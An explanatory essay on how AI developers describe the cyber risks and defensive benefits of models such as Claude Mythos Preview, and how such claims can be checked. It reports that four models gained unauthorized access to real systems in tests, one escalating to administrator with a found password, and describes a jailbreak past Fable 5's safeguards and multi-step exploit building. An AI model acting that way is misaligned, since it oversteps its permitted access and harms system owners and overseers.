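# AI Developers' Claims About Risk and Defensive Benefit, and How to Verify Them

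## What developers say about danger and defence

Companies that build advanced AI models often say that a new model is dangerous because it could help criminals or hostile governments break into computer systems, but that it will also protect people because it can help the owners of those systems find the weak points first. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, made both claims on 7 April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It declined to sell the model to the public and gave it to a selected group of technology companies and software foundations under the name Project Glasswing. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has combined warnings and promises in a similar way.

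Developers promise defensive benefit, meaning the harm a model prevents beyond what defenders would have prevented without it. Finding a flaw in a program prevents no harm until several people have acted on it. It is easy to mistake a claim that a model finds flaws for a claim that it prevents harm.

### From flaw to fix

Nearly all software contains bugs. Most are a nuisance, but some, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control. Security researchers look for them by reading code or by fuzzing, which means feeding a program millions of random inputs and watching for crashes. Both methods miss some vulnerabilities. OpenBSD is an operating system known for its security, but Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old vulnerability in it that let anyone crash a machine remotely.

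*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own technical account, describes how the model searches for vulnerabilities. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a short instruction that amounted to "find a vulnerability". The model read the code, looked for possible flaws, ran the program to test them, and either found nothing or produced a bug report with a demonstration. To avoid finding the same bug hundreds of times, the researchers pointed each copy of the model at a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked most likely to contain interesting bugs. A final copy then filtered out reports that were valid but trivial.

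The result is a candidate, a possible vulnerability that nobody has yet checked. An automatic tool can confirm errors in memory handling almost perfectly. Logic flaws are harder to confirm because the program runs as written but doesn't do what its designers wanted. Either way, someone has to judge how serious the problem is. In a progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic said that its staff or an outside security firm reproduce each candidate, reassess its severity and look for an existing fix before writing to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the software. Some maintainers ask for the raw reports without these checks. Much of the internet runs on open-source software, which is freely shared code. Many of its maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

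The finder reports the flaw to the maintainer privately, because publishing it would alert attackers to it. By long-standing convention, the finder waits 90 days before publishing the details or, if a fix arrives sooner, about 45 days after the fix. The maintainer uses that time to write a patch, a change to the code that removes the flaw. A publicly disclosed flaw usually gets a CVE, the standard identifier for a known vulnerability, though some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them.

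Once a vulnerability is patched upstream, every copy already running remains vulnerable until its owner installs the update. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, call this interval the patch gap, and they call a flaw that is public but not yet patched everywhere an N-day. N-days do a large share of real-world damage, partly because the patch reveals the flaw to anyone who compares the old code with the new. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the system that runs most of the world's servers. The model picked out 40 as potentially usable, and more than half of its attempts to build a working attack on those 40 succeeded. If a model speeds up discovery while installation stays slow, people who update late could be worse off than before for a while.

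Anthropic uses "zero-day vulnerability" for a flaw that the software's developers did not know about, whereas "zero-day exploitation" means attackers using a flaw before its public disclosure. When Anthropic announced thousands of zero-days in April, it meant thousands of previously unknown flaws, not thousands of attacks carried out or averted.

### Finding a flaw and using it

An exploit is a program or method that uses a vulnerability to do something unauthorized. Many vulnerabilities never get one. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library used in many other programs, that lets an attacker write a few bytes out of bounds, but Carlini and colleagues doubted that an attacker could do much with it. The model also found a number of remotely triggerable flaws in the Linux kernel, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them because of the kernel's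 other layers of defence.

FreeBSD, another operating system, shows the gap between finding a vulnerability and exploiting it. Its file-sharing server copies data from an incoming message into a space with room for 96 bytes, but the only length check allows up to 400, so as many as 304 bytes can spill into neighbouring memory. Exploiting this simple flaw took several steps. Mythos Preview first worked out how to make the server reveal the details a message needs to reach the faulty code. It then strung together fragments of the kernel's own instructions to add the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in as administrator. This sequence was more than 1,000 bytes long and had to fit into 200, so the model split it across six messages. The exploit gave anyone on the internet complete control of the server without a password, and no human helped after the first request.

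Building exploits is useful to defenders as well as attackers. Carlini and colleagues might have dismissed the FreeBSD flaw from the source code alone, because compilers normally add a guard value that catches this kind of overflow. Only the attempt to exploit it revealed that the guard was missing there. This information helps a small defensive team with hundreds of candidate flaws decide which to fix first, and it shows attackers which flaws they can use.

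The same abilities can help both attackers and defenders, so one announcement can carry both a warning and a promise. Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. According to Carlini and colleagues, its hacking ability came from general progress in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which also made the model better at writing patches. They expect defenders to gain the most in the long run, because defenders can fix bugs before new code ships. In the short run, they think attackers could gain more if AI companies release such models carelessly. They cite fuzzing as a precedent, since it also raised fears of helping attackers and is now a standard part of defence.

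Fuzzers are a weaker precedent than they seem, because a fuzzer only finds a crash, and someone skilled still has to turn it into an attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's main worry when testing Mythos Preview was that the model could turn flaws into complete chains of attack. The argument that defenders benefit in the long run may still be right, but it depends on who gets the model first, how long others take to catch up, and how many fixes people install in the meantime.

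### Project Glasswing, March to October 2026

The public learned of the model by accident before its launch, through a draft announcement that already covered both danger and defence. On 26 March 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files, including the draft, in a data store that anyone could search. In the draft, Anthropic called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities" and warned of a coming wave of models that would exploit flaws faster than defenders could respond. It also planned to let selected organizations use the model early to give them a head start.

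At the launch on 7 April, Anthropic's partners were the cloud providers Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Apple, Cisco and Broadcom, the security firms Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source projects. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received access. This was a restricted release, in which the model went to chosen organizations instead of the public. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits for its own model and donated $4 million in cash to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned.

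Anthropic makes two main claims in its launch text, *Project Glasswing* (2026): that Mythos Preview "demonstrates a leap in these cyber skills", and that the project is an important step toward giving defenders "a durable advantage". These are very different kinds of claim. The first is about ability, and Anthropic has test results to support it. When Anthropic asked its previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, to turn a set of known Firefox flaws into working exploits, the model succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits on the same task. Another team with access to both models could repeat the experiment.

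Anthropic hopes that defenders will gain a durable advantage over attackers, but it did not say how that advantage would be measured or when it would arrive. Its later wording varied. In May it wrote, in the present tense, that Glasswing helps the most important defenders gain "an asymmetric advantage". *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), its announcement of 2 June, described a "permanent" advantage that the company hoped to enable if it succeeded.

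In that June announcement, Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It said it was hurrying because it expected many other companies to have models of the same class within six to twelve months, perhaps without protections against misuse. It was still holding its own model back from general release because, it said, doing so safely would require very robust safeguards that neither Anthropic nor any other developer it knew of had yet built.

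One week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview, to everyone and said its safeguards were robust enough for this. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor the conversation and pass any request about hacking to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing partners received Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic had been working on these protections for months, so the two statements can both be true, but an outsider could not have predicted the second from the first.

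On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic, which could not immediately check users' nationality, switched both off for everyone. The government acted after researchers at Amazon used a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic answered that weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws, and that the technique exposed only routine defensive work. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked the technique. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, described the outcome as a fragile truce. Anthropic's answer may well have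 been correct, but the company had restricted Mythos Preview in April because it could find vulnerabilities in other people's code. This shows how much the description of a capability depends on the occasion.

Anthropic then widened access in steps. On 21 August, its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that business customers could use Mythos 5 through a scanning product. Customers receive a list of flaws and suggested patches but cannot prompt the model themselves, which makes it harder to misuse. A new fund offered $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

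On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with an existing scheme for vetted security workers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* now has three tiers. Defense Access is open to individuals and organizations, and covers work such as responding to break-ins, analysing malicious software and checking reported flaws. Red Team Access lets up to 75 people in an approved organization build exploits and attack systems whose owners have agreed to the test. Specialized Access, which the original Glasswing members now have, is for testing systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and the US government helps review each applicant.

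Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic tested the boundaries between these tiers with simulated multi-stage attacks. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50 attempts. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50, the same number as with no safeguards. Protection against this kind of misuse by people with Red Team Access therefore depends mainly on vetting and monitoring.

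### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's warnings started before Glasswing. In February 2026, Nolan notes, it released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high capability" for cybersecurity under its own risk rules. On 7 May it began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for vetted defenders, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). That month it also launched Daybreak, a programme that combines its models with its coding tools to find flaws, patch them and check the patches. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* presented Daybreak as a more open rival to the tightly restricted Mythos.

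In June OpenAI released a more capable GPT-5.5-Cyber and let approved security firms build its models into their products. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported that OpenAI also helped to fund Patch the Planet, an effort founded with the security company Trail of Bits to help open-source projects fix the security flaws found in them. More than 30 projects signed up, including the programming languages Python and Go, according to ITPro.

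The closest match to Anthropic's message came on 10 August, when OpenAI warned of fully autonomous attacks and said that defenders had "a narrowing window to prepare" (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). It responded with a new model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and two tiers of access. According to Tarre's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with specialist cyber model* (2026), Daybreak Blue offers general models with looser restrictions for defensive work, and Daybreak Red adds models for vulnerability research and for testing exploits. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that days earlier OpenAI had delayed its next model, Astra, because it reached critical hacking ability in safety tests. OpenAI has since released Astra.

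On the same August day, OpenAI made a bolder claim than anything in Anthropic's launch text. It wrote in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) that more organizations "can now find serious vulnerabilities, fix them faster ...". To test this claim about present results, one would need to know how fast these organizations fixed flaws before and whether attackers have fallen behind.

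Google has defensive systems that predate Mythos Preview. Big Sleep is an AI agent that hunts for unknown flaws, and CodeMender, which Google announced in October 2025, writes patches. Google is also a launch partner of Glasswing and sells access to Claude through its cloud service, so it is Anthropic's customer, distributor and competitor. Microsoft also joined Glasswing and sells Claude through its cloud. Anthropic's May report quotes Microsoft as expecting its number of new patches to "continue trending larger for some time". More patches may make software safer, but they may also create more work for everyone who has to install them and give attackers hints about the flaws before the patches are installed.

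### Who holds the evidence

When Anthropic launched Glasswing, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities it had found were still unpatched. Carlini and colleagues therefore described most of them only in outline, and conceded that this made some of their claims "difficult to verify". To partly address this, they published commitment hashes, which are short codes computed from documents. Anyone who later receives a document can recompute its code and confirm that the text hasn't changed, so Anthropic cannot invent a finding afterwards and backdate it. But a hash doesn't show how serious a flaw is, and Anthropic published a few dozen hashes at most, while claiming to have found thousands of vulnerabilities.

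The partners' findings are harder to check because the partners hold the details and Anthropic publishes totals and selected examples. Todd reports that Anthropic's largest figure is based on a survey that only some of the partners answered. Anthropic also controls who can use the model. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organizations lobbying Anthropic for two months for access. The company's current terms allow it to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

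Much of this secrecy is justified because details of an unpatched flaw would help attackers. But it also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the flaws are minor or the totals inflated. The developer has a product to sell, holds the model and much of the data, and decides what to publish and when.

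## Why commercial incentives may shape the description

A company can believe its own warning and still profit from it. Three days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, *What Anthropic's too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* (Nolan, 2026) considered how restricting the model's release might affect the company's planned initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Investors then valued Anthropic at about $380 billion, and its revenue was running at $30 billion a year. Nolan thought the restriction could benefit the company in the long run.

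### How a warning can sell a model

A model that can break into well-defended software must understand code very well, and many customers will pay to use that understanding for other purposes. When a developer warns that its model is good at hacking, these customers can infer that it is also good at programming. Glasswing brought Anthropic closer to such customers. Paulo Shakarian, a professor of artificial intelligence at Syracuse University, told Nolan that working directly with industry partners "plays really well with the chief security officers of the world".

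The promise to help defenders is also useful to a developer because it can justify almost any decision about access. In April, Anthropic used it to justify keeping Mythos Preview from the public. In June, when Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general sale, its product manager Dianne Penn told CNBC that with the right safeguards the technology could do "asymmetrically more benefits than harm" (interview reproduced in Low, 2026). Because the promise can support both withholding a model and selling it, outsiders can learn little from it about why the company did either.

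A shortage of computing power might also explain the restriction. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the security startup Charlemagne Labs, shared Anthropic's worry about misuse but told Nolan that the company probably lacked the hardware to offer such a large model widely. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* cites a Financial Times report, based on several people with knowledge of the matter, that Anthropic was holding the model back until it had enough capacity. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic later told investors it had underestimated its need for computing power. Anthropic might therefore have released the model to only a few customers in April even if it had been harmless, though this doesn't make the danger less real.

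### Claims that cost nothing

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the listener cannot check it. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Crawford and Sobel studied such messages when the sender knows the truth, the listener acts on the message, and the two want different things. They showed that the sender can convey some information if their interests are not too far apart, but only a range in which the true value lies.

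Crawford and Sobel's standard example applies easily to security. Suppose a model's usefulness to defenders lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A buyer wants to spend in line with the true value, while the developer wants the buyer to spend as if the value were 0.1 higher. The buyer cannot trust an exact figure, because a developer who expected to be believed would always add 0.1.

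The most informative arrangement that still works has only two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The buyer spends the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for the low message and 0.65 for the high one. A developer whose model is worth exactly 0.3 wants the buyer to spend 0.4, which is equally far from both amounts, so it gains nothing by switching messages. Developers whose models are worth more or less than 0.3 do best by reporting truthfully which side the model is on. If the developer's bias grows from 0.1 to 0.25, this arrangement also fails, and the buyer learns nothing from any message.

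In this example, the modest message is also more precise. "This helps a little" means the value is in the bottom 30% of the scale, while "this is a leap" could mean anything above that, from mildly useful to transformative.

People usually face some penalty for making false claims. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) models senders whose penalty, such as a fine after an audit, grows with the size of the exaggeration. Almost all of them still exaggerate, and listeners allow for it. A sender who told the truth would lose out, because listeners would mark down the honest figure as well. The senders with the most to boast about all make the strongest claims, so listeners cannot tell the excellent from the merely good. As the penalty rises, claims move closer to the truth. Kartik gives the example of stock analysts, who tend to rate a share too highly when their own firm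 is helping to sell it.

How far a claim should change a reader's mind depends on how often developers would make it if it were false. Take 200 new models, of which 100 really help defenders and 100 do not, so that a reader starts with a belief of 50%. Suppose that developers claim a defensive benefit for 95 of the 100 helpful models and for 80 of the unhelpful ones. The reader then hears 175 claims, 95 of them true, and should believe any one of them with a probability of 54%. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence, gives the same answer:

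P(true | claim) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.54

Now suppose that false claims carry a penalty, so developers make them for only 20 of the unhelpful models. The reader hears 115 claims, of which 95 are true, and the reader's confidence in each claim rises to 83%, even though its wording hasn't changed. These figures are invented, and nobody knows the true rates for AI companies, but they show why outside tests and penalties can make a claim more credible than stronger language can.

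In the example, a commercial motive raises the number of false claims from 20 to 80. This moves the reader's belief in the benefit back towards the original 50%, but belief would fall below 50% only if developers were more likely to claim a benefit that is missing than one that exists. A commercial motive is therefore a good reason to check a claim, but not by itself a reason to think it false. Showing that the claim is false takes evidence about the model.

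### What developers leave out

A developer can mislead people without saying anything untrue by publishing only its good results. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied this problem in 1981. In their models, sellers can withhold information but cannot lie, because buyers can verify whatever sellers disclose. Milgrom's *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) revisits what sellers withhold and how rational buyers respond.

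Their best-known finding is that withholding a bad result can fail to hide it. Suppose every developer has an audit showing that its model reduced customers' break-ins by 0, 10, 20 or 30%, each equally likely. If no developer published, buyers would assume the average, 15%. Developers with 20% or 30% would do better by publishing, so they publish. Buyers now assume an average of 5% for the silent ones, which gives developers with 10% a reason to publish too. Only those with 0% stay silent, and buyers can infer their result from that.

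This chain breaks if buyers cannot tell whether a silent developer has a result to hide. Suppose that only half of the developers commissioned an audit. Most silent developers then have no result, and buyers cannot distinguish them from those hiding a bad one. Developers with 20% or 30% still publish. Those with 0% or 10% get more credit by staying silent, because even perfectly rational buyers assume 11.7%, the average for all silent developers.

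AI companies are usually in this second situation. Outsiders rarely know which tests a developer ran, and nobody may have measured how many break-ins its customers avoided. Developers can also cite security as a respectable reason for silence. For example, Anthropic had reported severe new flaws in many important programs, but OpenAI had made no such claim for its model GPT-5.5. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, guessed from OpenAI's silence that GPT-5.5 was less impressive, because OpenAI had every marketing reason to look for such flaws. He conceded that OpenAI might not have tried very hard.

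Anthropic has published some unflattering results, including Mythos Preview's failure to exploit the Linux kernel remotely. This counts in Anthropic's favour, but readers still cannot tell what share of the model's failures they have seen.

### Buyers who cannot judge the product

In 1970 the economist George Akerlof explained how bad products can drive out good ones when only the seller knows which is which. The computer scientist Ross Anderson applied the idea to security in his 2001 paper *Why Information Security is Hard*. He imagines a market with 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, called lemons, worth $1,000 each. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. No owner of a good car will sell at that price. Buyers soon notice that only lemons are on offer, and the price falls to $1,000.

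Schneier (2007), in *A Security Market for Lemons*, describes the Secustick, a USB memory stick that supposedly erased itself after too many wrong passwords. Its maker said that French intelligence had approved it. The website Tweakers.net tested the device and found no self-destruct feature and no encryption. Schneier, a security expert, admitted that he could not tell whether a rival company's stick was any better.

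Buyers who cannot judge how secure a product is choose by qualities they can judge. Schneier recalls that of the more than 100 firewalls that competed in the late 1980s and early 1990s, the ones that were easy to set up won. Reviewers compared intrusion detectors, which watch networks for signs of attack, by how many attack patterns each one recognized, because they could count the patterns. An AI developer's count of vulnerabilities found appeals to buyers for the same reason, and it may be just as poor a guide to safety.

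Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, objects that Anderson overestimates what sellers know. A driver discovers within months whether a car is a lemon, but the owner of a burglar alarm can check that it beeps and still cannot easily find out whether it stops burglars, who look for ways around it and won't take part in a fair test. Grigg argues that the alarm's manufacturer may know no more than the owner. Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010) mentions a survey by the research firm Forrester, for Microsoft and the security company RSA, that fits this view. Nearly all the companies rated their own defences as equally effective, although the number and cost of their security incidents varied widely.

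Anderson and Grigg each seem to be right about part of the AI market. Anthropic knows far more than its customers about how Mythos Preview performs in tests, as sellers do in a market for lemons. But it may know little more than they do about how much harm the model has prevented. If so, an optimistic company could guess too high and promise too much defensive benefit without being dishonest.

The usual remedies are warranties, a seller's reputation and independent testing, but Anderson cautions that it matters who pays the tester. Under the US government's old Orange Book scheme, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Later European and international schemes made the vendor pay, so vendors looked for the most lenient laboratory. Anderson had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases under the international scheme and found it unsatisfactory in all of them.

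### Reasons to play down the danger

Alarming claims about a model can hurt a developer's business as well as help it. Officials who hear that a model is dangerous may restrict it, as the US government did with Anthropic's newest models in June. Anthropic had invited official attention by briefing senior US officials on the offensive and defensive abilities of Mythos before launching Glasswing, according to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Customers may also hesitate to connect their systems to a model whose developer describes it as skilled at hacking.

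Lawsuits also give developers a reason to say less about risk, since a victim's lawyers could quote a developer's own warnings to show that it knew of the danger. Insurance may not cover the damages. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to investors that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could cover a catastrophic AI incident. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also listed its public stance on safety as a business risk.

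People rarely invent facts that damage themselves, so a company's admissions of failure deserve more weight than its boasts. According to Mills, Anthropic told investors that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more login details, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic also offered the reassurance that it had found no evidence of the models pursuing goals of their own. The admission has some promotional value, because only a capable model could have done this, but few companies would choose to advertise a product by describing its unauthorized access to other people's systems.

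### What Anthropic told investors

On 1 June Anthropic announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft of its S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before first selling shares to the public. It expanded Glasswing the next day and released Fable 5 a week after that. The public version of the S-1 followed on 26 October, and Anthropic's shares began trading in November. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) puts the company's value at the time at about $2 trillion. The timing is consistent with Anthropic managing its announcements for investors, but it is weak evidence of that because a company growing this quickly is nearly always about to raise money.

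The S-1 is more useful evidence than the timing because false statements in it can bring legal penalties, which makes it much more credible than a blog post. If Anthropic had exaggerated the danger to impress customers, its warnings might have shrunk once its lawyers were answerable for them, but they did not disappear. Mills counts 69,800 words on risk, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing when it went public, and calls them the wildest risk factors in the history of IPOs. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that attackers had already used AI to discover vulnerabilities and write malicious software.

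The length of a filing's risk section is a poor measure of candour, because companies list risks partly to protect themselves if investors later sue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, concludes that the filing mentions the threat to human survival only briefly and plays down the danger "quite a lot". Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that one Anthropic researcher resigned in September, warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives", and that a colleague put the odds of extinction at more than 10%. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that the filing says little about the risks to everyone other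 than investors.

Mills and Mowshowitz can both be right, because the S-1 is extreme for a securities filing but mild compared with what Anthropic's leader and staff say in public. That is roughly what one would expect from people who believe in the danger and are also trying to sell shares. It fits less well with the idea that Anthropic made up the danger for its customers.

### GPT-2, a precedent from 2019

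OpenAI withheld a model as too dangerous before Anthropic did. In February 2019, when Amodei worked there, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote text by repeatedly predicting the next word. It published a small version and held back the full one, fearing that people would use it to mass-produce convincing fake text. Many researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity.

OpenAI then released larger versions of the model in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then, two computer science graduates from Brown University had built and published their own copy. In June 2020, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-3, as a paid service running on computers it controlled. OpenAI said this made misuse easier to stop and would also help pay for its research.

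The GPT-2 episode is better evidence about business incentives than about false alarms, though sceptics often cite it as one. Within 16 months of OpenAI's first warning, restricted access had become both a safety measure and a source of revenue. The feared harm didn't arrive in 2019, but that hardly settles whether the caution was foolish, because OpenAI had never said what evidence would show that it had been wrong. The comparison with Mythos Preview is also loose, because OpenAI was worried about what people might do with fluent text, whereas Anthropic could point to working exploits.

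### The charge of marketing and the replies

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, accused Anthropic of "fear-based marketing" over Mythos. He compared the company to someone who builds a bomb and then offers the people underneath it a shelter for $100 million (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). At the time, however, Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million in credits. Altman conceded that some of the safety concerns were real, but argued that fear is an effective way to justify leaving AI in the hands of one supposedly trustworthy company. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, had made a similar complaint about Amodei in 2025, which Amodei vehemently denied (Fortune, 2025).

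Altman's accusation looks inconsistent with his own statements and OpenAI's conduct, though this has no bearing on whether Anthropic exaggerated. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* recalls a 2015 blog post in which Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and a 2023 public statement on the risk of extinction that both he and Amodei signed. OpenAI also later restricted its own hacking models and warned that defenders were running out of time.

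Schneier had no rival model to sell. In June, Schneier (2026) called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* and accused the press of parroting the company. Schneier's two substantive complaints, that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws and that Anthropic was withholding the details, were fair. Schneier also wrote that it was "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. One reader, Chris Drake, commented under the post that without the missing data, Schneier could not know this either. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the file-transfer project curl, could judge better because he had a scan of curl's own code.

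The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, suspected that Mythos was less alarming than it sounded, but praised Anthropic for not releasing it. In *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he quotes a friend who thought it impossible to separate real concern from fear used as a sales technique, and who therefore wanted government oversight. The friend is probably right about Anthropic's intentions, since outsiders cannot observe them. But anyone with access to the model can test what it can do without knowing why Anthropic announced it as it did.

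Wiblin, who put the chance that people had overstated Mythos at 50%, gives the most careful reply to the sceptics. Anthropic's commitment hashes tie it to particular findings, and its credibility will suffer if it cannot produce them. In the Bayesian example, this increases the penalty for a false claim. Tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute were broadly consistent with Anthropic's account, though the institute used more measured language. Security fixes in Firefox also rose from 25 in January to 423 in April, although Wiblin credits part of that rise to an older Claude model and better tools. Banks, software companies and governments with more information than the public were behaving as if the claims were true, but Wiblin admits that some may have signed confidentiality agreements or wanted to keep good relations with Anthropic.

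In an April video, Wiblin described Mythos as an AI that could break into almost any computer on Earth, but later withdrew the claim as overstated. Anthropic had not claimed that much in its launch text. Some of the exaggeration around a new model comes from people who do not work for the developer and are in a hurry to explain it.

Other critics accuse Anthropic of making itself look too safe. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, joined a coalition that attacked the company's safety branding on 18 November, just before its shares began trading. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. Anthropic is thus accused both of overstating the danger in order to sell its model and of understating its own part in that danger in order to sell its shares. Either accusation may be true, but a profit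 motive could explain both equally well, so it is not much help in deciding between them.

### What the critics sell

Several of the firms that question Anthropic's claims compete with it. AISLE, which uses AI to find bugs in open-source software, gave small, cheap models the pieces of code in which Mythos Preview had found its showcase flaws, and reported that these models could find many of the same flaws. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, concluded that the advantage lies mostly in the system around a model, which picks the targets and checks the results, and AISLE sells such a system. Vidoc Security, another security company, ran a similar test and reached a similar conclusion.

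VulnCheck, whose researchers have criticized Anthropic's record of fixes, sells data on which vulnerabilities attackers are using. Its customers need that data more if most newly found flaws turn out not to matter much. News outlets also have commercial incentives. The Decoder, which sells subscriptions by promising AI news without the hype, ran a headline announcing that the myth of Mythos was crumbling. The article itself was more cautious and noted that neither company disputed the model's overall performance.

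These interests don't prove the critics wrong, and readers can give the critics credit for admissions on the same terms as Anthropic. Fort later added a result that was inconvenient for AISLE. In a follow-up test, all the models recognized the flawed FreeBSD code, but most of the small ones also reported a flaw in the corrected version, where there was none. False reports create work for the people who have to check them. Fort argued that this only confirmed the need for a good system around the model. He may be right, but publishing the result gave readers the evidence they needed to disagree.

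In November, days after Anthropic's listing, Alt Security, a firm that tests software with its own AI tool, took some findings to Newsweek. It had found dozens of flaws in programs that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard Anthropic created for connecting AI assistants to other software. The headline tied the flaws to "Anthropic tech", but Alt Security's co-founder Noa Hen told Matthews that most of them came from how other developers had used the standard, and declined to blame any one AI company. The firm stood to gain from the publicity. But one of the flaws was in software from Amazon Web Services, which had confirmed it in a bulletin on 27 October, thanked the researcher who reported it and told customers to upgrade. Those customers could rely on Amazon's confirmation, whatever Alt Security's motives.

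## Turning a claim into something that can be tested

Amazon could confirm Alt Security's finding because it concerned a specific flaw in a specific piece of software. A promise of "a durable advantage" for defenders is too vague to check in the same way. To make it testable, someone has to specify the model version, the defenders, the baseline for comparison, the outcome to be measured, and the deadline. If any of these is left open, the developer can choose a convenient answer after seeing the results.

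### Anthropic's durable advantage

Even the name "Claude Mythos Preview" covers more than one model, which confused the debate about its abilities. Some sceptics said that it was hardly better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence by a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that this was true of an early internal version, but that Anthropic gave its partners a much stronger one in April. Anthropic's public dashboard of flaws (2026) also pools the findings of several Claude models, so its totals cannot confirm a claim about any one of them.

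"Defenders" might mean the companies that joined Glasswing at the launch, the organizations that Anthropic added in June, or everyone who runs software. Apple has a large security team to act on what the model finds, while a volunteer maintainer may just get a longer list of things to fix, so we couldn't infer much about the volunteer from a good result for Apple. The list of defenders also has to stay the same throughout the test. Otherwise organizations that got little from the model could drop out, and their results wouldn't be counted.

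The defenders' results should be compared with what they would have achieved with the same money but without Mythos Preview. The money needs to be the same because Anthropic's partners received usage credits along with the model. Epoch AI found that 21 organizations reported many more serious flaws after the launch, but could not tell how much of the rise came from a better model and how much from more spending on the search.

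For the outcome, zero-day exploitation by attackers is much closer to what people care about than a count of flaws found.

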